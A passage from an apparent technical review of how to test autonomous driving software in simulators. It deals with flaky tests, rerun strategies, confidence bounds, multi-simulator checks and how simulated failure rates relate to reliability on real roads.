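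Zhao and colleagues note that a software update also invalidates the model, because the failure probability may no longer be constant. Suppose a driving system passes 19 runs and crashes in the twentieth. The developer fixes the fault, and the new version passes 40 runs. Those 40 passes support an upper bound of 7 percent on the new version's failure probability. Adding the earlier 19 passes would lower the bound to 5 percent, but they came from the old version, and counting them leaves out the crash that followed. There may be good engineering reasons to think that a small fix did not change the rest of the system's behaviour, but the old verdicts cannot establish this.

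### Stopping when the answer looks clear

De Gelder and Op den Camp check the results after every run when they estimate whether a simulated human driver would crash in a particular situation more than half the time. They stop when the binomial probability of a result at least as extreme, assuming a 50 percent crash rate, falls below 1 percent, or after 100 runs. Reaching the 1 percent threshold takes at least seven runs, because seven crashes in a row have a probability of 0.5⁷, or 0.8 percent, as do seven runs in a row without a crash.

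The 1 percent limit applies to a single check, but the stopping rule makes up to 94 checks. If the true crash rate is barely above one half, the chance of wrongly stopping with the verdict "below one half" is already about 2.4 percent by the 25th run. That may be acceptable for sorting situations into broad categories. The effect is larger when someone keeps checking for the answer they want. With normally distributed data, someone who checks a 95 percent interval at ten evenly spaced points and stops if it ever excludes the true value will reach a wrong conclusion about 19 percent of the time. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot control policies, links many common forms of p-hacking to this kind of stopping without correction for repeated checks.

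A *confidence sequence* allows constant checking. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes it as a series of intervals that is valid at all sample sizes together, so the evaluator can stop whenever the results suggest it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after n runs is

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

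The evaluator divides the total permitted error δ, for example 0.05, among all possible stopping points. The shares δₙ add up to δ, however long the evaluator continues testing.

The intervals from this simple version are too wide for most driving tests. They are ±26 percentage points after 100 runs and ±9.5 after 1,000, and showing that a failure probability is below 5 percent would take about 4,200 runs without a failure. More refined sequences are narrower, but a fixed plan is often easier. An evaluator can decide in advance to make 59 runs and claim a failure probability below 5 percent only if all of them pass. The evaluator can stop at the first failure, because the claim can no longer be made, but starting a new series after a failure raises the chance of a false claim. A system that fails exactly 5 percent of the time has a 4.8 percent chance of passing one series of 59 runs, but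 a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three.

### When reruns are worth more than new tests

New tests are the better use of computing time only if they cost little to create. A realistic junction may take an engineer days to build and check, while another run costs a few minutes of computing. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs per test:

J = √((W/V) × (cost of a new test / cost of a run))

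In the worked example, if creating a test uses as much of the budget as nine runs, the formula gives about three runs per test. With a total budget of 1,000 runs, 83 tests run three times each give a standard error of 1.93 points. Running each test once or ten times would give about 2.2, so the exact choice matters little. In the Apollo figures, runs of the same test mostly agree, so one run per test would be about right at the same ratio. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate V and W, then using the rest of the budget on new problems.

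Diagnosing a failure requires reruns, however little compute new tests take. *Delta debugging* looks for the cause of a failure by removing parts of a test and checking whether it still fails. If the original test fails in 30 percent of runs, it will still pass 70 percent of the time after an irrelevant parked car is removed, and a single passing run would suggest that the car caused the failure. Nine runs are needed for at least a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure again.

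Valle and colleagues repeat each shortened test and compare its failures statistically with those of the original. Their faster methods try removing several events before confirming the removals with repeated runs, and backtrack if the failure has disappeared. In experiments with a lift dispatcher and two robots, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that had added irrelevant variation.

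Reruns are also the only direct way to find a rare failure in one particular test. If a driving system might hit a pedestrian once in 1,000 runs at a certain school crossing, ruling out a rate that high takes about 3,000 clean runs of that test. Running 3,000 other tests would give a better estimate of the system's average failure rate, but could miss the problem at that crossing.

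## What to do with a test that gives both results

Apollo hit the waiting car in 4 of 20 runs of the same test. Some evaluators would drop the test because its result is unstable. Others would record a failure because Apollo did crash, or record a 20 percent chance of failure. An engineer might replay one of the crashes exactly, or count the crash only if it also happens in a second simulator. The sensible choice depends on what caused the variation and what the evaluator wants to know.

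### Discarding the test

Discarding a flaky test is reasonable if the simulator is at fault, since neither verdict is then good evidence about the driving system. It also helps when building a dataset that needs a clear label for each test. Birchler and colleagues discarded flaky tests for this reason when training a model to select tests, and they lost few. In the worst of Amini and colleagues' set-ups, however, discarding flaky tests would have removed nearly three quarters of the tests for one requirement.

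Some researchers remove the source of the variation instead. Amini and colleagues cite a study that reduced flakiness by taking traffic lights out of its tests, but those tests could no longer show how the driving system behaves at a red light.

The main objection to discarding unstable tests is that they are often close to real failures. In Huai and colleagues' data, discarding them would have removed 187 of the 658 tests that had revealed a collision. Discarding also leaves some unstable tests in the set, labelled as passes, because ten runs expose almost every test that fails half the time but miss many that fail rarely.

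Discarding individual runs is easier to defend. Physically impossible runs were rare in Amini and colleagues' experiments, and an evaluator can exclude and repeat them. It helps to define what counts as impossible in advance and to check passing runs as well. An evaluator who inspects only the crashes will find reasons to excuse some of them, and the failure rate will be too low.

### Replaying the decision that failed

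Engineers need to reproduce a fault to repair it, but making a whole run repeatable can be difficult and can change the system under test. For example, Li and colleagues switched off Apollo's multithreading, so they tested the software in an unusual configuration. Huai and colleagues' method, DeFT, leaves the full run as it is and makes only the planning module repeatable, which works because Apollo's planner is deterministic.

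The method has five steps:

1. Run the full test once and record the messages that Apollo's modules exchange.
2. For each path the planner produced, work out which messages it had probably used. The planner starts when a prediction of other road users' movements arrives, so it must have read its inputs between that moment and the moment it published the path. DeFT picks a time in this interval at random. It usually takes the newest message of each kind before that time, but sometimes an older one, because messages can arrive late. It never goes back to a message older than the one it chose for the previous path.
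3. Feed these inputs to the planner in their original order, so that its internal memory builds up as it did in the full run.
4. Compare the new paths with the recorded ones to check that the reconstruction worked.
5. Find the path that led to the crash, meaning one that would take the car to the point of collision at the planned time. The replay counts as a failure if the planner produces this path again.

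DeFT reproduced the faulty path for all 658 collisions in each of nine replays. Huai and colleagues also tried it on Autoware, using that system's official test suite. The median distance between replayed and original paths was zero, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 metres when they reran the full tests.

Replaying the planner also saves time. Rerunning the full test until the crash came back took 57 to 334 seconds on average, depending on the test generator. The replay took 15 to 79 seconds, a saving of 43.69 to 77.64 percent. These times seem to exclude reconstructing the inputs, which takes roughly 13 to 45 seconds per test. Including it would reduce the saving on the first replay to about 19 to 71 percent for the seven generators with published figures. Later replays can reuse the inputs, so the full saving applies to them.

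The replay is repeatable, but it leaves out most of the driving system, so it does not test how Apollo locates the car, detects objects, predicts their movements or controls the steering and brakes. If late messages contributed to the bad plan, the recorded inputs already include their effect. An engineer who fixed the delays without changing the planner would therefore see the same failure in the replay.

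A successful replay after a repair is weak evidence of safe driving, because the test passes as soon as the planner stops producing the old path, even if the new path would also end in a crash. The recorded inputs stay the same whatever the planner does, as in open-loop evaluation, so the replay cannot show how the rest of the drive would go. The replay also fails every time until someone changes the planner, although the full Apollo test failed in only a fifth of its runs. A replay is useful for diagnosis, but its pass rate does not estimate how often the full system would pass.

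### Counting any failure

It makes sense to count a test as failed if any of its runs fails, as long as the variation between runs is within what a real car would encounter. A crash then shows that the driving system can fail in that situation, however many runs it passes. Amini and colleagues tested how much this rule matters when a program searches for failures at random. They compared a search that ran each test once with one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result.

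The researchers ran each search 20 times, trying 50 tests each time, for a total of 1,000 tests per version and set-up. The table gives the number of failing tests found with ten runs per test, followed by the number found with one.

| Requirement | CARLA, built-in autopilot | CARLA, Pylot | BeamNG, town junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 611 / 203 | 12 / 0 | 669 / 240 |
| Distance to vehicles | 645 / 0 | 66 / 19 | 744 / 712 |
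| Distance to static objects | 888 / 122 | 0 / 0 | 328 / 325 |
| Arrival | 489 / 225 | 0 / 0 | 227 / 129 |

The autopilot figures do not fit the rest of the paper. For distance to vehicles, running each test ten times found 645 failing tests and running each once found none, yet the verdict changed between runs in only 66 of 1,000 tests. At least 579 of the 645 must therefore have failed every time, so a single run would have found them. The other three autopilot rows have the same problem, so the Pylot and BeamNG results are better evidence.

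In those two set-ups, running each test ten times still found more failing tests on most requirements, but took ten times as many simulations. In 1,000 simulations with one run per test, the search found 19 Pylot tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle. At that rate, running 10,000 different tests once each would find about 190, compared with the 66 that the ten-run search found in the same number of simulations.

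This is not peculiar to Pylot. A test with failure probability p fails at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, while n different tests that each fail with probability p produce n × p failing tests on average. Since

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p

running new tests finds at least as many failing tests on average, as long as they come from the same source and cost little to create. The ten-run search also found more extreme results, such as smaller distances to other vehicles, but it had ten times as many chances to find them.

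The experiment shows that a single pass is a poor reason to call a test safe. If the 1,000 Pylot tests were the same in both searches, a single run of each would have recorded 47 of the 66 failing tests as passes. The experiment also shows that counts of failing tests from two studies are comparable only if both ran each test the same number of times. Amini and colleagues think earlier comparisons between test generators generally remain valid because researchers repeated the whole search for each generator, though the absolute counts may be inaccurate.

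The any-failure rule also counts failures that the simulator causes, and at least one of these is more likely to occur when a test is run more times. Someone watching a recording of each crash would notice a car spinning on the spot, but not an unrealistic message delay.

### Predicting which tests need reruns

Amini and colleagues tried to run fewer simulations by training classifiers to predict whether a test was flaky from its settings and the measurements from a single run. The classifiers' F1 scores were 85 percent for CARLA's autopilot, 82 percent for Pylot and 96 percent for BeamNG. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that the classifier flags.

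Two of these scores are less impressive than they look, because flaky tests were so common. At least 68 percent of the BeamNG tests and 64 percent of the autopilot tests counted as flaky, so flagging every test as flaky would give F1 scores of at least 81 and 78 percent. For Pylot, doing so would give at most about 60 percent, so its classifier had learned something useful.

The classifiers also predict noticeable soft flakiness, not a change of verdict, so an evaluator who reran only the flagged tests could miss others whose verdict changes.

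When the researchers used the classifiers to decide when to stop rerunning a test, the search needed 3,631 simulations for Pylot instead of 10,000. The worst cases it found were more extreme than those from one run per test but less extreme than those from ten. Training the classifiers had required 1,000 tests with ten runs each, which takes about 39 days for Pylot on one machine. The method therefore saves time only if the evaluator searches repeatedly with the same set-up. Amini and colleagues warn that a classifier may not work for another simulator or driving system. An update to the driving system could cause the same problem.

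### Reporting how often the test fails

A failure rate, such as four failures in 20 runs, gives a developer more information than a single verdict of "fail", and it can be compared with the rate for the next version of the software. Reporting the rate also avoids the bias that comes from reducing several runs to one verdict.

The load on the test computer can change the rate, so the evaluator should also report the computer and its load. The rate does not identify the cause of the failures, and an average over many tests can hide one test that fails most of the time. Publishing the number of failures and runs for each test makes such a test visible and takes almost no extra work.

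### Requiring the same failure in two simulators

A failure that appears in only one simulator may come from how that simulator models tyres, steering or camera images. In an example from Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco's *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system drove the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity, a simulator originally built for teaching, but left the lane in BeamNG and in Donkey, a simulator for small self-driving cars.

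Rerunning a test in the same simulator checks whether a failure repeats, and running it in a second simulator checks whether the failure depends on the first simulator's model of the world. A test that passes in one simulator and fails in the other is not necessarily flaky, since each simulator could give the same result every time.

An earlier method called *digital siblings* searches for failures separately in each of two simulators. It then runs the tests from each search in the other simulator and combines the results, giving priority to tests with the same outcome in both. Sorokin and colleagues point out that each search can spend a long time refining tests that fail in only one simulator, because the method compares results only at the end.

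Their own method, MultiSim, runs every road in both simulators during the search. A genetic algorithm creates new roads by swapping sections between existing ones and changing the angles and lengths of bends. It favours roads where the car strays far from its lane, by similar amounts in both simulators, and roads that differ from those already tried.

Sorokin and colleagues compared the methods on three lane-keeping systems, using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They counted a failure as *valid* only if it recurred in all five reruns in every simulator the search had not used. On average, 70 percent of the failures from MultiSim were valid, compared with 65 percent from digital siblings and 47 percent from searches in one simulator.

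Part of the gain over one simulator comes from how the comparison was set up. Tests from MultiSim and digital siblings had already failed in two simulators before validation, so they had only one left to fail in. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and it gives a more mixed result. For DAVE-2, an older neural network that steers from camera images, the best single-simulator search found about as many valid failures as the best pair and found its first one sooner. For TCP, a newer system that also uses a planned path, two of the three pairs found more valid failures than any single-simulator search.

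The choice of simulators also mattered. When MultiSim used BeamNG and Donkey, 99 percent of the failures it found for DAVE-2 were valid, but only about a quarter of those it found for TCP were. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that some pairs of simulators are better at exposing problems with vehicle control and others with vision, so an evaluator would have to find out which pair works for a new driving system.

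Requiring agreement can also throw away real failures. A failure that occurs in 80 percent of runs in the validation simulator has a 33 percent chance of occurring in all five reruns. A failure as intermittent as Apollo's, at 20 percent, would pass this check about 3 times in 10,000. A failure that occurs every time in one simulator but not in another may also be worth investigating. DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a short stretch of road led into a left turn in BeamNG, but not in Donkey. That could be a simulator problem, or BeamNG's images could have exposed a weakness in the system's vision.

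Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when two simulators would give different verdicts, so that the search could skip those roads. For DAVE-2, the roads it flagged lay between groups of roads that passed and groups that failed. Skipping flagged tests raised the average number of valid failures from 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2 and from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP. But it also removes tests near the failure boundary, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to locate that boundary.

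Simulators can share errors, so agreement between them does not show that a result is correct. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies. If both gave tyres too much grip, a car could get round a sharp bend in both simulators but slide off the road at a similar bend in real life. The study's definition of a valid failure has the same limitation because it relies on a third simulator.

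The approach is also hard to apply beyond lane keeping. The roads in this study had no other traffic, and the simulators needed matching roads and scenery. Osikowicz and colleagues could not run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive without substantial changes because the two simulators they used have different sensors and data formats. For most systems tested on Bench2Drive, using a second simulator is not yet practical.

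### Shortening a test that fails only sometimes

A long test often contains much that has nothing to do with its failure. Valle and colleagues' version of delta debugging removes such parts and compares groups of runs to check that the failure is still there. Their basic method works as follows:

1. Run the original test 30 times, group similar failures together and choose the largest group as the target.
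2. Remove everything after the failure, then remove the first half of what is left.
3. Run the shortened test 30 times. Keep the change if the target failure still occurs often enough and its measurements, such as where it happened, do not differ detectably from the original.
4. If the change passes this check, remove more. Otherwise, restore part of what was removed and try again.

In one example, a small rover leaves its track at the 17th of 20 points along a route. The method drops the last three points and tries starting at the 9th, then the 13th. It ends with a test that runs from the 14th point to the 17th, so an engineer has four points to examine instead of 20.

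Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so the faster version runs each one once and continues if the failure looks typical of the original ones. It does all 30 runs only when a single run does not reproduce the failure or when it has a final candidate. If that check fails, it goes back to an earlier version of the test. A third version first looks for calm moments to restart from, such as when every lift in a building is stopped with its doors open.

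The table shows average results for this third version with 30 runs per full check. The reduction is in the simulated time needed to reach the failure.

| System | Reduction in time to failure | Runs that reproduced the failure | Time to shorten one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift dispatcher, six tests | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover, three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
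| Robot arm, three long tasks | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

Using fewer runs per check can save time but produce shortened tests that reproduce the failure less reliably. On one rover circuit, using ten runs per check instead of 30 cut the debugging time from 3.3 to 2.0 hours, but the shortened tests reproduced the failure in only 56 percent of runs instead of 100 percent. For the robot arm, ten runs worked about as well as 30.

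The rule for accepting changes may help explain why shortened tests failed more consistently than the originals. It allows any increase in the failure rate but only a limited decrease. For example, if the original fails in half its runs, a shortened test has to fail in at least 37 percent of its runs.

The higher failure rate helps with debugging, but it means a shortened test cannot replace the original for estimating reliability. The method also needs enough failures to compare. If only three of 30 runs fail, a statistical test will rarely detect that the shortened test produces a different failure.

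Restarting a driving test partway through can change its outcome, so it may be safer to keep the early part of the drive and remove parked cars or other road users one at a time.

### A pilot check of 30 tests

Before choosing a rule, an evaluator needs to know how unstable the set-up is. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 tests ten times each. These 300 runs would take about 28 hours with Pylot and 60 hours with TransFuser, at the speeds Amini and colleagues report.

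A pilot of this size is enough to detect widespread flakiness. If one test in ten is unstable enough to show both verdicts in ten runs, a pilot of 30 tests has only a 4 percent chance of finding none of them. If all 30 give consistent verdicts, the share of such tests could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In MetaDrive, where only 3 of 1,000 tests were flaky, a pilot would usually find none.

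The 30 tests should be a random sample of those the evaluator plans to use. A pilot on empty roads would be misleading for tests with traffic, where BeamNG's verdicts were far less stable. The computer should also be as busy as it will be during the main evaluation.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

| Purpose | What to run | How to use the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Many different tests, once each | Investigate every failure, including those that do not return |
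| Diagnosing a fault | Replays or shortened versions of one failing test | Check that the failure is still the same one |
| Checking a new version | The same tests on both versions, with reruns where verdicts differ | Compare failure rates |
| Estimating a failure rate | Tests drawn at random, usually once each if new tests are cheap | Average all runs, including those of flaky tests |

A developer looking for faults can accept some false alarms, because an engineer will examine each failure anyway. Agreement between simulators can help the engineer decide which failures to examine first. But false alarms and discarded crashes both change an estimate of the failure rate, so an evaluator has to set the rules for excluding runs before seeing the verdicts.

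Flaky tests cause the most confusion when a developer is checking a new version. Suppose a developer runs 220 tests once before an update and once after it, and 40 of the tests fail half the time. Even if the update changes nothing, about ten tests will pass before it and fail after it, and another ten will do the opposite. The developer can find out whether the update made a difference by rerunning those 20 tests on both versions. The original verdicts should not count in this comparison, because the developer selected the tests whose verdicts had changed.

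Confirming that a particular fault is gone can take more runs than finding it did. If the old version of Apollo had a true crash rate of 20 percent, 14 clean runs of the new version would be fairly convincing, since the old version would have 14 clean runs in a row less than 5 percent of the time. But four crashes in 20 runs are also consistent with a true rate of about 6 percent, and at that rate the same confidence would take about 50 clean runs. A replay can show within minutes whether the planner still chooses the faulty path, so it makes sense to start there and run the full test only if the replay passes.

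## From a simulated failure rate to reliability on the road

An evaluator who draws tests at random, averages all the runs and reports the right interval has measured how often a driving system fails in a simulator. Suppose it fails 0.1 percent of simulated left turns. To conclude that it will also fail about 0.1 percent of left turns in a real city, the evaluator needs five premises:

1. The tests match the operational profile, either because the evaluator drew them from it or because the evaluator weighted the results to fit it.
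2. Behaviour in the simulator, including how much it varies, resembles behaviour on the road.
3. The verdict rule marks every real failure and nothing else.
4. The tested driving system is the one the cars will use.
5. There are enough runs to support the claimed rate.

More runs help only with the last of these. If the simulator is unrealistic, a billion runs would estimate the simulated failure rate very precisely, but that rate would still be wrong for the road.

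### Weighting results by the operational profile

Suppose an evaluator tests a driving system in three kinds of situation, and an operator is considering two places to use it. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Failures in tests | Failure rate | Met per 100 km, suburb | Met per 100 km, city centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 2 in 20,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 100 |
| Left turn across traffic | 10 in 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 30 |
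| Pedestrian stepping out | 100 in 5,000 | 2% | 0.2 | 4 |

If the car meets situation k on average nₖ times per 100 km and fails with probability pₖ each time, the expected number of failures is the sum of nₖ × pₖ. If failures are independent, the reliability over 100 km is

R = e^(−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃))

- Suburb: 0.010 + 0.020 + 0.004 = 0.034 expected failures, so R is 96.7 percent.
- City centre: 0.010 + 0.060 + 0.080 = 0.150 expected failures, so R is 86.1 percent.

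The same 30,000 runs therefore give quite different reliability estimates for the two places. The raw failure rate over all runs, 0.37 percent, is too high for both because the evaluator simulated pedestrians far more often than a car would meet them.

The profile also shows where more testing would help. The estimate for following another car is based on only two failures, and its 95 percent interval extends up to 0.036 percent. At that rate, the expected number of failures in the suburb would rise from 0.034 to 0.060. In the city centre, pedestrians account for more than half of the expected failures, so uncertainty about car-following matters less.

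Recorded traffic is the obvious source for the frequencies. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves between eight driving states, defined by whether the car is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking. But frequencies based on human drivers may not fit an automated car. For example, other drivers may cut in more often in front of a cautious system that leaves long gaps.

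Weighting by kind of situation also assumes that the failure rate within each kind is the same everywhere. If gaps in traffic are shorter in the city centre, 0.2 percent underestimates the failure rate for left turns there. Situations that nobody thought to test have a weight of zero.

A system that performs well on average can still drive worse than people do in one kind of situation. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

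### Realistic and unrealistic noise

No situation on a real road ever repeats exactly, and a perfectly repeatable simulator can hide a fragile decision. A noisy simulator is more realistic in this respect, but a failure probability also depends on how large the variation is and where it comes from.

Suppose the ego vehicle clears an oncoming van by 20 centimetres on average, and the clearance follows a normal distribution. The chance of contact depends heavily on the standard deviation:

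- 5 centimetres: 0.003 percent
- 10 centimetres: 2.3 percent
- 20 centimetres: 16 percent

The average clearance is the same in all three cases. If thread timing causes the variation, the amount of variation depends on what else the computer is running, and the resulting failure rate has no connection to the failure rate on the road.

Variation from thread timing also doesn't represent the variation a car meets on the road. Thread timing does not make roads wet or other drivers impatient, and it changes independently with each run, whereas real conditions can last all day. Suppose it rains one day in ten, and a driving system fails 1 percent of left turns in rain and none in dry weather, so that it fails 0.1 percent overall. A car that makes 100 left turns a day has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure on a rainy day and no chance of one on a dry day. If failures were independent of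 the weather, the chance would be 9.5 percent every day. An operator with 1,000 cars would want to know that the failures are concentrated on rainy days.

Engineers can calibrate randomness that they deliberately model. Popov and colleagues counted a car as braking if it decelerated at 2 m/s² or more, then estimated the rate of each change of state from how many times it occurred and how long cars had spent in the previous state. Fast cars between junctions began to brake 2,870 times, or about 171 times per hour spent in that state.

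Calibration can still leave a lot of uncertainty. One rate in the model, 1,800 per hour for fast cars that began to brake within a junction, comes from only two observations. Under the model's assumptions, its 95 percent interval runs from about 220 to 5,000 per hour. The model also assumes exponentially distributed times, so a driver who has gone a minute without braking is as likely to brake in the next second as one who has just stopped braking. Real drivers probably don't behave like that. But other researchers can check these assumptions against more recordings, which they cannot do with thread timing on someone else's computer.

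The best arrangement is probably a simulator with as little unintentional non-determinism as possible and modelled randomness on top.

### Comparing simulators with each other and with a real car

Simulators with different levels of detail often give different verdicts on the same test. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 tests in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The simple simulators used approximate vehicle motion, and in some tests also gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users. The verdicts agreed on 78.5 percent of tests for Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, and on 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, a path planner.

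Those figures make the simulators look more alike than they are, because nearly all the agreement is on passes. Only 1.7 percent of the tests failed in both simulators, while more than a fifth failed in only one. So of the tests that failed in at least one simulator, no more than about 7 percent failed in both. The two simulators could therefore produce similar failure rates from quite different failures.

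Some of the disagreement may come from flakiness, since the researchers ran each test only once per simulator. If a test fails half the time in both simulators, single runs will disagree half the time even if the simulators match perfectly. Running each test several times in each simulator would separate flakiness from real differences between them. The detailed simulator could also be wrong, even though the researchers use it to decide which failures are genuine.

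In experiments with a full-size car, Lambertenghi and colleagues altered camera images and laser measurements, first in recorded data and then during live driving. The alterations consistently made object detection worse in a laser-based version of Autoware Mini, but the size of the decline poorly predicted whether the car failed. Although the study compared real driving with recorded data rather than with a simulator, it suggests that matching a simulator's sensor data to real sensor data is not enough to make simulated results comparable with real driving, because similar detection errors can affect the driving differently.

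A more direct check is to stage the same test on a track and in the simulator. Measuring the clearance in each run is much more useful than recording only a pass or fail. In the example with the van, suppose the clearance has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in the simulator and 10 centimetres on the track. The real failure rate would then be about 700 times the simulated one. A dozen track runs would reveal the difference in spread about nine times in ten, even if the car never touched the target. With verdicts alone, 59 passes on the track would only show that the failure probability is below 5 percent.

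This check still assumes that the clearance follows a normal distribution, even at the extremes. If a failure happens once in 100,000 turns, an evaluator can check braking distances, detection ranges and delays on a test track, but not the failure rate.

### Verdicts that miss real failures or add false ones

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong verdict. *False rejection* occurs when a test fails a driving system for something no system could have avoided, such as another car swerving into it with no time to brake. *False acceptance* occurs when a system can pass without driving well, for example when the ego vehicle can get through a green light without changing its speed.

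The effect on a failure rate is easy to calculate. Let p be the true failure probability, s the share of real failures that the rule detects, and f the share of good runs that it wrongly fails. The observed failure rate is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a system really fails in 0.01 percent of runs, and the rule detects 90 percent of those failures but also wrongly fails 0.1 percent of good runs. The observed failure rate is then about 0.11 percent, 11 times the true rate. When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the rule wrongly fails only a small share of good runs.

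An engineer can remove most false alarms by watching every failed run. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the passes, which hardly anyone watches. Watching a random sample of passes would help, but a small sample will contain few missed failures if they are rare.

The rule must also detect the same kind of failure that the reliability claim is about. A passenger's risk of injury includes collisions caused by other vehicles, which Gao and colleagues' benchmark leaves out. The rate of deaths depends on speed, the people involved and the design of the car, so a rate of simulated contacts does not measure it.

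### When the deployed system differs from the tested one

Researchers often test a slightly different system from the one a car would use, as Li and colleagues did when they switched off Apollo's multithreading. Engineers may also shrink a neural network before installing it in a production car, because the car's computer has limited memory and power.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, measured what such changes do to driving. They used a simulator of small robot cars and a network with 73,986 parameters, which they tested on lane following, avoiding pedestrians and stopping at signs. After each change, they ran the same five groups of tests:

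- Removing 91.6 percent of the parameters made the network fail all five groups.
- Training the smaller network to imitate the original in all five groups restored its performance on all of them.
- Storing the retrained network's numbers as 8-bit integers made it fail again in some groups where the car had to stop and then set off.
- Storing them in a 16-bit format instead preserved all five groups.

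The same 8-bit conversion did not cause this damage in the original, larger network. A developer who had tested only the larger network might have concluded that the conversion was safe.

Comparing commands would not have revealed the problem either, because the differences stayed within the researchers' tolerance while the driving got worse. These are tiny networks in a simplified world, so compression may affect commercial systems less. Even so, it is sensible to test the final software, preferably on the car's own type of computer.

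### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, made the best-known calculation of how much driving a reliability claim needs. They started from the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If an automated fleet has a constant death rate of r per mile and deaths are independent, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet's rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive far enough that a clean record would be only 5 percent likely at that rate:

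e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed to show, with no deaths, that the death rate is below a limit. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data from roughly 96 deaths.

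The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same for all 12 years, which is hard to imagine. As Irfan and colleagues note, Kalra and Paddock concluded that road driving alone is an impractical way to demonstrate reliability.

Demonstrating a low rate of less severe accidents takes less driving. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average German driver at about one per 100,000 hours. Showing a rate below that would take about 300,000 accident-free hours, or just over four months with 100 cars driving around the clock.

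Simulation seems to avoid the need to drive 275 million miles. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every 1,000 miles, and one in 100 failures in such a situation kills someone. A driving system then matches the American death rate if it fails in 0.109 percent of these situations. About 2,750 simulated runs without a failure are enough to show that its failure rate is lower, and they take an afternoon or a few weeks of computing.

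The saving comes entirely from the two assumed rates. If dangerous situations actually arise every 100 miles, the same 2,750 clean runs support only a death rate ten times higher. The evaluator needs evidence for both assumptions, and some of it has to come from real roads.

### Accelerated sampling and Bayesian methods

An evaluator can reduce the number of runs further with importance sampling, as de Gelder and Op den Camp did. The evaluator must know the true frequency of each situation and have a sampling plan that covers every way the system can fail. Suppose a system always fails in a rare situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 real cases, but the evaluator samples it only once in a million runs. In 10,000 runs, there is a 99 percent chance that the evaluator never sees it, and the estimated failure rate will look precise but be too low. If the situation appears once, it gets a weight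 of 100 and adds one percentage point to the estimate, although its true contribution is 0.01 points.

If a crash needs a rare sequence of random events, an evaluator can make that sequence more common in the simulator and then correct the result for the change. The correction requires the sequence's original probability, which is known when the simulator models the randomness. It can't be made for non-determinism caused by thread timing, because nobody knows the probability of a particular sequence of timings.

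Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the burden in a different way, by giving credit for evidence from before the test drive. Suppose the target is a death rate below b, the human rate, and the assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that the rate is no higher than ε, a tenth of b. The least favourable case puts this probability at exactly ε and the rest just above b. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the fleet meets the target is at least

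θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

The number of clean miles needed to reach 95 percent confidence depends strongly on θ:

| Confidence before driving (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who starts out 50 percent confident needs slightly more than their full figure, because the method uses the worst case for the remaining 50 percent. The reduction therefore depends on having good reasons for confidence before the fleet has driven far.

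Popov and colleagues argue that this confidence has to come from an approach that engineers can verify mathematically, or at least one that does not need another huge amount of data. Simulation results could contribute, but then the assessor also relies on assumptions about the simulator. A 90 percent belief based mainly on a simulator that nobody has checked against a track would lower the calculated test requirement by 199 million miles without reducing the risk on the road.

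### The dispute over untested cases

Li and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees about essential properties, and that developers should design driving systems to be rational and determinate, which most of the eight systems they tested were not.

They reason that an evaluator can run only a tiny fraction of possible tests and so needs a way to infer the results of the rest. Rationality lets the evaluator extend a pass to easier tests, and determinacy lets them extend it to runs that start partway through. Without these properties, a pass is evidence only about the test that was run, even if the evaluator has sampled every region of the parameter space.

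A statistician could fairly object that random sampling requires neither property. Suppose a driving system crashes at an irregular set of gap widths that together make up 1 percent of gaps on the road. Testing the hardest gap would reveal little, but testing gaps drawn at random from the operational profile would still give an unbiased estimate of that 1 percent failure rate, however erratic the system is. The estimate covers untested gaps because any of them could have been in the sample.

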